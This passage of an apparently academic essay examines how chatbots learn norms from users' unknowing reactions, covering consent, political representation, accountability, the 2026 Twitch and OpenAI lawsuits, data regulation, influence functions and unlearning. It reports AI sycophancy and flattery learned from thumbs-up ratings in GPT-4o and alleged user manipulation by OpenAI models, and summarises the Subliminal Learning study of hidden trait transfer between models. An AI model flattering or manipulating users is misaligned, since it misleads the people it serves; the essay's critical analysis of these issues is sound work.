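If Google had paid every user a cent for the second word but kept quiet about its purpose, it would have met the demand for wages, but users still wouldn't have agreed to the transcription. The players in Zittrain's example would be just as horrified to learn what they had done if the government had paid them generously. The complaint about exploitation is strongest when it concerns the total, because a company can make a fortune from billions of contributions that are each worth a cent. How to divide that fortune matters, but people could all agree on a division and still not know what their judgments were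 teaching a machine.

### Sharing data and shaping a norm

Consent to the use of data usually concerns privacy. People want to know who will read their messages, how long the company will keep them and whether anyone could identify them. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft states that it removes names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training on them, and blurs faces in images. This protects the people who wrote the messages, but it doesn't change what the model learns from their judgments. If a man tells a chatbot to stop being so soft on his lazy employee, the company can delete both names and still train the chatbot to be harsher.

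He might not mind the company reading his message, but he might object to the company using it to teach its chatbot how to treat employees. He wrote it about one person while in a bad mood, and he may think a chatbot should usually be kinder than he was that evening. Another user might happily tell the company that its chatbot flatters people too much, but not want to hand over the conversation about her health in which she noticed it. Neither user can make that choice with a single switch for "improving the model".

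People can consent to a purpose without knowing every result, as patients do when they join a drug trial. Companies often can't predict exactly what effect users' input will have. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that thumbs-up clicks would help make GPT-4o sycophantic. But a company could tell users, in a notice beside the thumbs-up button, that their rating may change how the chatbot answers everyone. That would be enough for users to consider whether they want the chatbot to treat others the same way.

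Even perfect consent from contributors would not cover everyone their words affect. A manager can permit the use of his own words, but he can't consent for other people. His employee will live with the harsher advice that other managers get and, like the protester in Zittrain's game, hasn't agreed to anything.

### What one person's refusal changes

A person who objects to this use of their input can opt out, but that may make no difference to the model. If someone had managed to skip reCAPTCHA's unknown word, the next visitor would have been asked to type it instead.

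One person who opts out of a large dataset has almost no effect on the norms a chatbot learns from it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the reactions of a million people, of whom 600,000 prefer deferential answers and 400,000 prefer frank ones. If one person who prefers frankness opts out, the share who prefer deference rises from 60% to 60.00006%. The chatbot will be just as deferential as before, including to the person who left.

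If many like-minded people opt out, the chatbot can end up further from what they prefer. Suppose half of those who prefer frankness leave because they also care more about privacy. That leaves 600,000 people who prefer deference and 200,000 who don't, so the share preferring deference rises from 60% to 75%. Under the training formula used earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the chatbot would go from giving the frank answer about once in 59 times to about once in 59,000. If the people who left had been a random mixture, its behavior would have stayed the same.

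A company can still guess what someone wants after they opt out. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to choose answers that suit a short description of a user, and such a model can learn from other people what users of that kind tend to like. Withdrawing may also come too late, because, as King and colleagues note, a company may keep using models trained on people's data after deleting the data itself.

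Refusing can still matter to the person who refuses. A player who learns the truth about the face-matching game and quits will not save the protester if thousands of others keep playing. But she has good reason to quit, because she will no longer be the one who identifies him. Asking for her consent would give her that choice, but protecting the protester would require stopping the game.

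## Whether unknowing input gives people a say

Suppose a company harvests reactions from people whose views match the population's on every question, reads each reaction correctly, and trains a chatbot that reflects those views in exactly the right proportions. The chatbot would behave as people, taken together, would like it to. But they may not have had a say in how it behaves, because nobody asked them.

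### Resembling people and acting for them

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "representation" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes. In one sense, a representative stands for people by resembling them, as a parliament does if it has the same proportions of women, farmers and pensioners as the country. In another sense, a representative acts for people with their authority, which voters give a politician in an election and can withdraw at the next one. This authority depends on permission rather than resemblance, so someone who shares all your opinions still can't sell your house unless you authorize them to.

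Pitkin thought that representation by resemblance left no room for accountability. People can object that a representation doesn't resemble them, but resemblance gives them no power to remove it.

Harvested input can at most make a model resemble people. The philosopher Wendy Salkin holds that people authorise someone only if they consciously grant a power, and contributors who don't know about the training can't do that. Salkin also describes "unwitting representatives", whom an audience treats as speaking for a group without their knowledge. Many contributors are in this position. If a woman tells a chatbot to stop lecturing her and the company takes this as a sign of what users in general want, she has become their spokesperson without a chance to consider whether other people might need the lecture.

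Political scientists count pressure from customers as one form of accountability, so a defender of harvesting could argue that users can hold a company to account by leaving. But a company can't tell from a cancelled subscription which norm the customer disliked, and many of the people affected, such as a tenant whose landlord sends a letter written by a chatbot, aren't customers.

Anne Phillips argues that politicians from excluded groups can raise interests that others have overlooked. A company can likewise learn of neglected complaints from chat logs, but the people who made them have no further part in the decision, while politicians can argue for those interests and vote on them.

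### Behaviour as a ballot

Someone might answer that people's behaviour works as a vote, and works better than most votes. Public meetings attract people with strong opinions and free time, while harvested input also includes people who never volunteer for anything, and it takes none of their time. It also relies on judgments of particular responses, which people are good at making. Almost everyone will agree that a chatbot should be "respectful", but a man who has just read its advice about his drinking knows whether that advice was respectful enough.

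Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that an AI system that learns from behaviour could respond to people in real time and avoid doing things that nobody wants. The comparison with voting is also partly literal, since a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. Real elections are imperfect too, because many people don't vote and many voters know little about what the parties propose.

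Suppose a town sets the speed limit on a residential street by secretly measuring how fast people drive there. The measurements cover every driver, including those who never attend council meetings. Most drive at 35 miles an hour, so the town sets the limit at 35. Some of these drivers live on the street and would have voted for 20. They drove at 35 because they were late, and they didn't know they were setting the limit.

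A voter has to know that a vote is taking place, and people whose input is collected covertly don't know this. If the company told people about the training, some of them would probably react differently, as the ultimatum game experiments suggest.

A voter also needs to know what question they are answering. Even an ill-informed voter can find this out, because a ballot paper states the question before anyone answers, but someone who collects input covertly can choose the question afterwards. For example, the WildChat question about hoods could count for or against the previous answer, depending on which researchers were reading it.

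People must also be able to change their minds. Users can react differently tomorrow, while voters may wait years for the next election, which is a good point in favor of the ballot view. But people usually reconsider a vote because they remember how they voted and dislike the result. Someone who doesn't know that last month's thumbs-up helped make a chatbot more flattering has no reason to take it back. Voters can also persuade one another before they vote, but millions of users can't do that if none of them knows they are deciding anything together.

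This matters little for norms that affect only the person who reacts, such as the length of a recipe, but it matters more for the speed limit, which also affects other people.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that people's behaviour should decide what AI does, even if a company could interpret it perfectly. People sometimes want things that harm them, and they have wishes about other people's private lives, some of them malicious. People who have had little all their lives may expect little. A tenant used to insults, for example, might thank a chatbot for explaining a letter that was merely cold. Perfectly representative data would still contain these preferences, in proportion to how common they are.

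Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Gabriel argues that facts about what people do can't by themselves settle what they ought to do. It follows that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices".

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different values can accept as fair, not to have philosophers find the true morality and program it in. Reasonable people would still disagree with that morality, so the programmers would be imposing their values on everybody else. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles, and harvested input falls short in each.

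One way to choose values for AI models is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they see them as part of a contract between citizen and state. Chat logs might show that users everywhere dislike being insulted, but they can't show that these users endorse a principle against insulting anyone, even people they dislike.

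John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Behind the veil, you would choose a rule for letters about unpaid rent without knowing whether you would be sending or receiving them. A landlord who presses thumbs-up on a threatening letter knows that he is the sender. Even a balanced collection of reactions from landlords and tenants would come from people who knew their own position.

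The third approach is to let people discuss and vote on the principles. Gabriel thinks this can make the principles legitimate, because people have actively endorsed them, and that giving each person one vote expresses their equality. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise argues that principles are legitimate only if people first had the right to discuss and influence them. Harvested input gives people influence but doesn't let them discuss the principles.

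The first two methods can also leave real people out. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, such as transparency and fairness, but with differing interpretations. Companies and other private organisations had written the largest share. A company that works out for itself what people would choose behind the veil hasn't asked anyone either. So Gabriel's argument also counts against a company that stops harvesting reactions and relies on its own idea of fairness.

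### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that people's preferences are the wrong target for AI. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and those preferences change with time, context and the people around them. The researchers propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road.

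This proposal changes how we should interpret ratings. When a company asks paid raters which of two answers is less harmful, the raters apply a standard, regardless of which answer they would enjoy reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think such ratings can help a model learn the standard. The owner of the wine-stained coat, by contrast, wasn't applying any standard for chatbots when she rephrased her question. By this reasoning, harvested reactions are a worse guide to the standard than paid ratings, even if they come from a better mix of people.

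The researchers give the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. That answer is enough if the aim is to please users, but in deciding what the chatbot should do, the writers of the stories also have a claim, and perhaps a veto, which a better sample of users would not give them.

The best-known theoretical case for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves satisfy the standard conditions of rational choice and share the same beliefs about the world. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

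U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how much the first person values outcome x, and w₁ is how much that person counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences have this form or that we can compare them on one scale. But even if we accept the theorem, we can't calculate the sum from a tally of reactions, because it doesn't record how strongly people feel. The weights also need a justification, such as Harsanyi's argument that everyone should count equally, but a chat log gives heavy users more weight.

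Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep preferences as information about what people care about, which gives harvested input a smaller but still useful role. A company could learn from its logs that people often find its chatbot's advice on grief cold, then take that finding to the people negotiating the standard.

One objection is that people will never agree on norms. The researchers reply that designers could use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. They add that people don't need a shared standard where an AI system hardly affects anyone else, and that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. The point about shared standards works for a chatbot's sense of humour, which each user could choose. But using hypothetical agreement requires somebody to predict what people would agree to. A company could make that prediction from harvested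 chats, and the people in them would again have had no say.

### What people asked for when they knew

Researchers have also asked people openly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one such project, which produced the data Elle later used to test reward models. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, who gave informed consent and earned £9 an hour. The participants first described in their own words how an AI should behave. They then held conversations with 21 models, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without being told what a good answer was.

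In the American sample, even the most popular model would have been a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it was shown with three others picked at random. The researchers also simulated letting groups of 100 Americans choose a model for everybody. All-white groups seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse for people who were not white.

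Kirk and colleagues published the PRISM data for others to use and did not train a new model on it. They call people's participation in data harvested from the internet "involuntary or cooptative", but they describe participation in their own project as still "thin", because people who give feedback seldom share in the profits. They say that participation requires "being asked and being heard". PRISM asked people for feedback, but whether they are heard depends on the developers who could use the data.

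Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, re-examined the 1,500 descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. Those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted facts that they thought political correctness was hiding. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour and 33% against. People also attached conditions, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A company probably could not infer that condition from a thumbs-up.

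The researchers also checked 50 of the conversations for accuracy. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how people who want the truth can reward errors they don't notice. If choosing an answer counts as having a say, these participants may have favoured the opposite of what they wanted.

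This study also has limits. It used the same online workers as PRISM and did not change any model. The workers' answers averaged only 40 words, so they may have left out things they took for granted. Two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers contained.

### A constitution from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did change a model, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to help write another constitution. They chose participants to match the population in age, gender, income and region, and told them that the result would be rules for training an AI chatbot.

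Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, which left 275.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The researchers had tried to limit the majority's power. A program sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a statement. It has 77% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the cut-off of about 0.72. This scoring protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough to form a group. If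 3% of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement still scores 0.94.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics.

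On another test, the public's model matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not reproduce their own political opinions. A company that trained a model on their harvested political arguments would have matched their opinions more closely, but without the impartiality they asked for.

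The public had limited control. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow any particular principle.

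These objections also apply to harvesting, often with more force, since contributors can't dispute a collector's choices without knowing about them. The objection about the small number of participants is more complicated, because a well-chosen sample of 1,000 can be more accurate than a huge collection of chats. But accuracy doesn't give a sample the authority to speak for others. The 1,002 participants knew what they were doing, but other American adults had not chosen them, so they represented those adults only by resembling them.

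The others did get a list they could read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the choices of unseen raters. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two kinds of accountability: explaining what you have done, and facing a penalty if you have done it badly. The researchers provided the first kind by publishing the constitution and the votes behind it. But neither the participants nor the rest of the public could impose a penalty, or require Anthropic to use the rules in its products.

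## Who answers for norms learned this way

A published constitution lets people question a model's norms but not correct them, and accountability requires both. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. By this definition, someone must explain the reasons for a model's norms to people who are entitled to ask and can get the norms corrected.

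Suppose a tenant receives a threatening letter about the rent and learns that a chatbot drafted it. She can complain to her landlord, but to hold someone accountable for the norm behind the letter, she would need to find out who decided how the chatbot writes to tenants, have a right to hear their reasons, and be able to get the chatbot changed. That is hard with any AI model, and covert harvesting makes it harder.

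### Complaints that come too late

People can't object to a use of their input that they don't know about. On 12 August 2026 the streaming site Twitch announced a setting that lets streamers stop Amazon, its owner, from training generative AI on their channels. Rijo (2026) explains in *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* that training stays on for anyone who doesn't change the setting. Eight days later the streamer Warren Pandiscia sued both companies, alleging that they had trained on creators' content for years without disclosing it in Twitch's terms or privacy notice. A Twitch executive, Mike Minton, had confirmed the practice at an event in 2024, though only for prototypes. Few streamers are likely to have heard him. Pandiscia's lawyers therefore argue that the time limit for suing should not run while creators had no way of finding out. Even if a judge agrees,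 Amazon may have finished the models long before the creators could object.

People who find out that their input was collected may still not learn what happened to it. When streamers asked whether Amazon had already trained on their content, Minton, by then Twitch's chief product officer, said he didn't know, according to The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training*. Pandiscia names one Amazon model, the video generator Nova Reel, but can say only that he believes its "proprietary data" includes Twitch content.

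Amazon has already used this kind of ignorance as a defence. Three YouTube creators accuse it of training Nova Reel on videos it scraped. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon asked the court to throw out the case as "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked the company to certain datasets. Amazon has the records that would settle the question, and a court can order a company to hand over such records, but plaintiffs usually have to survive a request to dismiss the case before they see them.

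Finet points out in *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content* that, according to Twitch's help pages, streamers can opt out only of future training. Viewers can't opt out at all for messages they type in someone else's channel, because the channel owner's setting determines whether Amazon may train on them. Yet viewers' jokes, insults and encouragement express far more values than Pandiscia's streams of himself building Lego sets.

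### Who could answer for a norm

We normally hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen and prevented. Contributors who don't know about the training could do neither. A landlord who pressed thumbs-up on a threatening letter that a model drafted may owe his own tenant an apology, but he didn't decide that his click would affect letters to other tenants. By contrast, the people who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hateful messages knew that it learned from them and set out to corrupt it. They share the blame with Microsoft, which had chosen to let strangers teach it.

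A letting agency that offers landlords another company's chatbot usually can't see the training data. But it can test how the chatbot writes to tenants, instruct it to be polite and stop using it if that fails, so the agency should answer for the letters it helps to send. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of false information from a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay compensation. But a company that deploys a model can correct only its own use of it, and landlords at other agencies would go on sending threatening letters.

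Companies that pass data on can tell the contributors and ask them first. YouTube does this when other companies want to train on its creators' videos. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, the setting is off by default, and creators can turn it on and choose which companies to allow. Twitch instead enrolled people by default, which Minton defended by saying, "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." Minton expected people to refuse, whereas the judge in the reCAPTCHA case had thought it obvious that the user would have agreed.

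Twitch should therefore answer for what its streamers and viewers knew about the training. It can't explain most of what a model learns from them, because Amazon decides how to train on the data. The company that trains the model chooses the input, defines what counts as approval, and has the records and earlier versions of the model. It can explain a norm and correct it for everyone, so it should carry most of the responsibility. OpenAI trains on chats with its own product, so it both collects the data and decides how to train on it.

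### "The model only reflects its users"

If a company blames users for a norm its model learned from their reactions, we can test that explanation by keeping those reactions the same and changing only the company's decisions. A change in the norm would show that the reactions aren't the whole explanation.

The excuse often fails this test. The same 60–40 split in user reactions can make a chatbot deferential most of the time or nearly always, depending on the penalty weight the company chose. Peng and colleagues corrected very few labels, and their reward model went from usually rejecting justified refusals to usually preferring them, even though the users' reactions were the same in both versions.

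If a chatbot flattered people under every reasonable choice of weights and filters, the company could fairly say that its own choices hadn't caused the flattery. But it would still be responsible for deciding to release the chatbot, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for printing letters that readers wrote.

Companies also overrule their users when they want to. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to anthropomorphise itself. Some users like flattery, and in the PRISM project, most of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human wanted it to. OpenAI may be right to overrule such wishes, but a company that can remove norms it dislikes is also responsible for those it knows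 about and leaves in place. If it never noticed some norms, we can still ask whether it looked for them.

### One company's rules for its puzzles

hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, labels data for paying customers and shows questions to millions of website visitors a day. hCaptcha's *AI Ethics Policy* describes how it decides which questions to allow. Staff find out who each new customer is and what the labels are for, and they review requests later. They consider, for example, whether the customer represents a country known to violate international law and whether it would probably use the labels to discriminate, even legally. They also ask whether the purpose is morally acceptable according to their "interpretation of typical Western societal norms".

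When hCaptcha first published the policy in July 2020, it announced that it would no longer accept questions about umbrellas. Labelled pictures of people with umbrellas help driver-assistance systems recognise pedestrians, but they could also have helped somebody find protesters, and demonstrators in Hong Kong had become known for carrying umbrellas. hCaptcha didn't mention Hong Kong, but it checked a year of requests and found none about umbrellas from a government or a known supplier of state surveillance software. A person who clicks on umbrellas to log in can't tell whether the request came from a carmaker or a police force, much like the players in Zittrain's imaginary game.

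With this policy, hCaptcha gives the public more of an explanation than most companies do, but no way to check it or appeal. The company investigates its own customers and decides whether they pass. People in virtually every country solve its puzzles, yet it judges the puzzles' purpose by its reading of Western norms, so someone in Jakarta may help with a project that most of her neighbours would reject. hCaptcha also explained the umbrella ban by the "potential for confusion" among people who saw the question, but a rule based on how a question looks won't stop a harmful request that looks innocent.

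People had at least seen the questions, and hCaptcha published the policy partly because some asked why they got particular ones. A chatbot user sees nothing comparable when a company counts a rephrased request as a complaint.

### Rules about data and rules about behaviour

American regulators have made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the photo app company Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition for business customers. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy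 algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon's doorbell company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' private videos.

All three orders depended on how the company had obtained or used the data. Under the same approach, a company could train a rude model on openly collected insults and keep it, but could lose a kind model if it had tricked people into supplying the examples. The FTC came closer to regulating behaviour in its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that Rite Aid's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had to delete the pictures and the algorithms developed from them, and to stop using face recognition for security for five years.

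Other rules require companies to describe their training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary that covers where the data came from, whether it includes personal information and what types of labels it contains. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary too, and the official template includes a question about whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. A user could learn from such a summary that a company trains on chats, but the company doesn't have to disclose how much weight it gives to a thumbs-up. That weight can affect the model's norms more than the clicks themselves.

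EU data protection law doesn't always require consent for training. A company can rely on a "legitimate interest" if the interest is lawful, the company needs the data to pursue it, and people's rights don't outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that this could justify training an AI model. It told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably expect the training, and said that mentioning it in a privacy policy may not be enough to create that expectation. A company that uses people's data unless they find an opt-out buried in its terms may therefore fail the test.

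*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's highest court held that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them who will receive it before passing it on, even if the recipient can't identify them. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell European users about its contractors even though the contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI did not answer when a reporter asked where it had told users that humans might read their chats. It pointed to a help page only after the article came out.

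These rules protect people's data, and a model can keep a norm it learned from data that a company used unlawfully. Regulators can order the company to erase the dataset or, in some cases, the model. But the Board also said that if a company can show that its finished model involves no personal data, data protection law does not apply to the model's later use. A chatbot that has learned from managers' messages to be harsh with lazy employees can keep that norm without storing information about any manager or employee.

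A few rules apply directly to how AI systems behave. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, whatever data they learned from. In the United States, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will have to answer for a norm its models learned, regardless of whose clicks they learned it from. But a chatbot that is only slightly too deferential, or slightly too hard on tenants, probably breaks none of these rules.

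### The lawsuits of 2026

Pandiscia's case against Twitch and Amazon rests largely on a change to Twitch's terms. Until 12 August, the terms tied Twitch's use of creators' content to "monetizing the Twitch Services". According to Pandiscia, on the day Twitch announced the setting, it replaced this phrase with wording that covers its affiliates' business, including Amazon's. He argues that Twitch wouldn't have needed the change if the old terms had allowed the training. Finet expects the companies to reply that creators had consented, even if the terms did not mention AI.

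Pandiscia also claims unjust enrichment and unfair competition, as the reCAPTCHA plaintiff did without success. He has a better chance of showing that he lost something, because companies pay for this kind of material. His complaint cites Google's deal to pay $60 million a year to train on Reddit posts. He wants money, and he wants Twitch and Amazon to delete the data and stop using models "to the extent derived from such material". As of late August, the court had not assigned a judge and neither company had responded.

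Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about their privacy. They object that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a chat but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

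A Hawaii mother filed another proposed class action against OpenAI on 13 October, on behalf of her children, aged 12 and 16. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports her allegation that ChatGPT collected sensitive information from them without parental consent. *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of training its models on the data and claims that its terms are void for minors under California law. If the terms are void, OpenAI can't defend the training by saying the children accepted them. A day after the filing, OpenAI had not responded in court and no judge had ruled. The eight states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent.

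The family wants OpenAI to return what it gained from the data, and is seeking a share in the company. That could give the children some of the profits, but it would hardly let them decide how ChatGPT talks to other children.

### Tracing a norm to its source

To explain a norm fully, a company would have to trace it back to the training data. One method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more:

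influence of example z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the set of all the model's adjustable numbers, and f is the output being studied, such as the probability of a deferential answer. L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits the example z, so ∇L shows how training on z would shift each number. H⁻¹ corrects for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the numbers, and ∇f shows how much the output changes when they change.

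For a model with billions of numbers, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Roger Grosse and colleagues, 2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion numbers and found that influence was typically spread over many passages of text. In larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an idea with the answer, not just its wording. A company might therefore learn that stories about strict bosses had made its chatbot harsher, but it would rarely find one writer responsible.

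Harvested reactions are even harder to trace, because several models may process them before the chatbot learns from them. The WildChat user's complaint about a short essay, for example, was only one cause of what Llama learned.

Tracing a norm to a type of input is easier. A company can train one version of a model with thumbs-up clicks and another without them, then compare their answers, much as Han and colleagues varied the weight given to hearts. That would be enough for most complaints. The tenant needs to know whether the company rewarded the chatbot for pleasing landlords, not which landlords liked threatening letters. Only someone with the data and enough computing power can run the comparison, so a regulator would need access to both or would have to order the company to run it.

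### Removing the data and keeping the norm

The surest way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it, which is expensive for a large model. Even then the norm may remain. Suppose a court orders a company to delete children's reactions and retrain its chatbot. Of the company's million reactions, 600,000 favour deferential answers. Children supplied 100,000 of the million, and 70,000 of theirs favour deference. When the company complies, the share favouring deference falls from 60% to 58.9%. With the penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds used earlier, the new chatbot would give the deferential answer 97.3% of the time instead of 98.3%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

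Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, which takes less computation than retraining it. But the model may only appear to forget. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The study tested the removal of knowledge, not norms, and a norm supported by thousands of different examples could be even harder to remove.

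A norm can also spread to other models before anyone deletes the model that first learned it. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, although the sequences contained no reference to them. This worked when both models started from the same base model, as successive versions of a company's chatbot might. An order to delete the first model would therefore also have to cover models trained on its output.

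A company can often correct a norm without tracing it or deleting anyone's data. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one without having to find out who had pressed thumbs-up. The developer of the landlord's chatbot could likewise train it on examples of fair letters. This would help the tenant more than deleting every landlord's chats, but data protection law gives her no right to demand this training.
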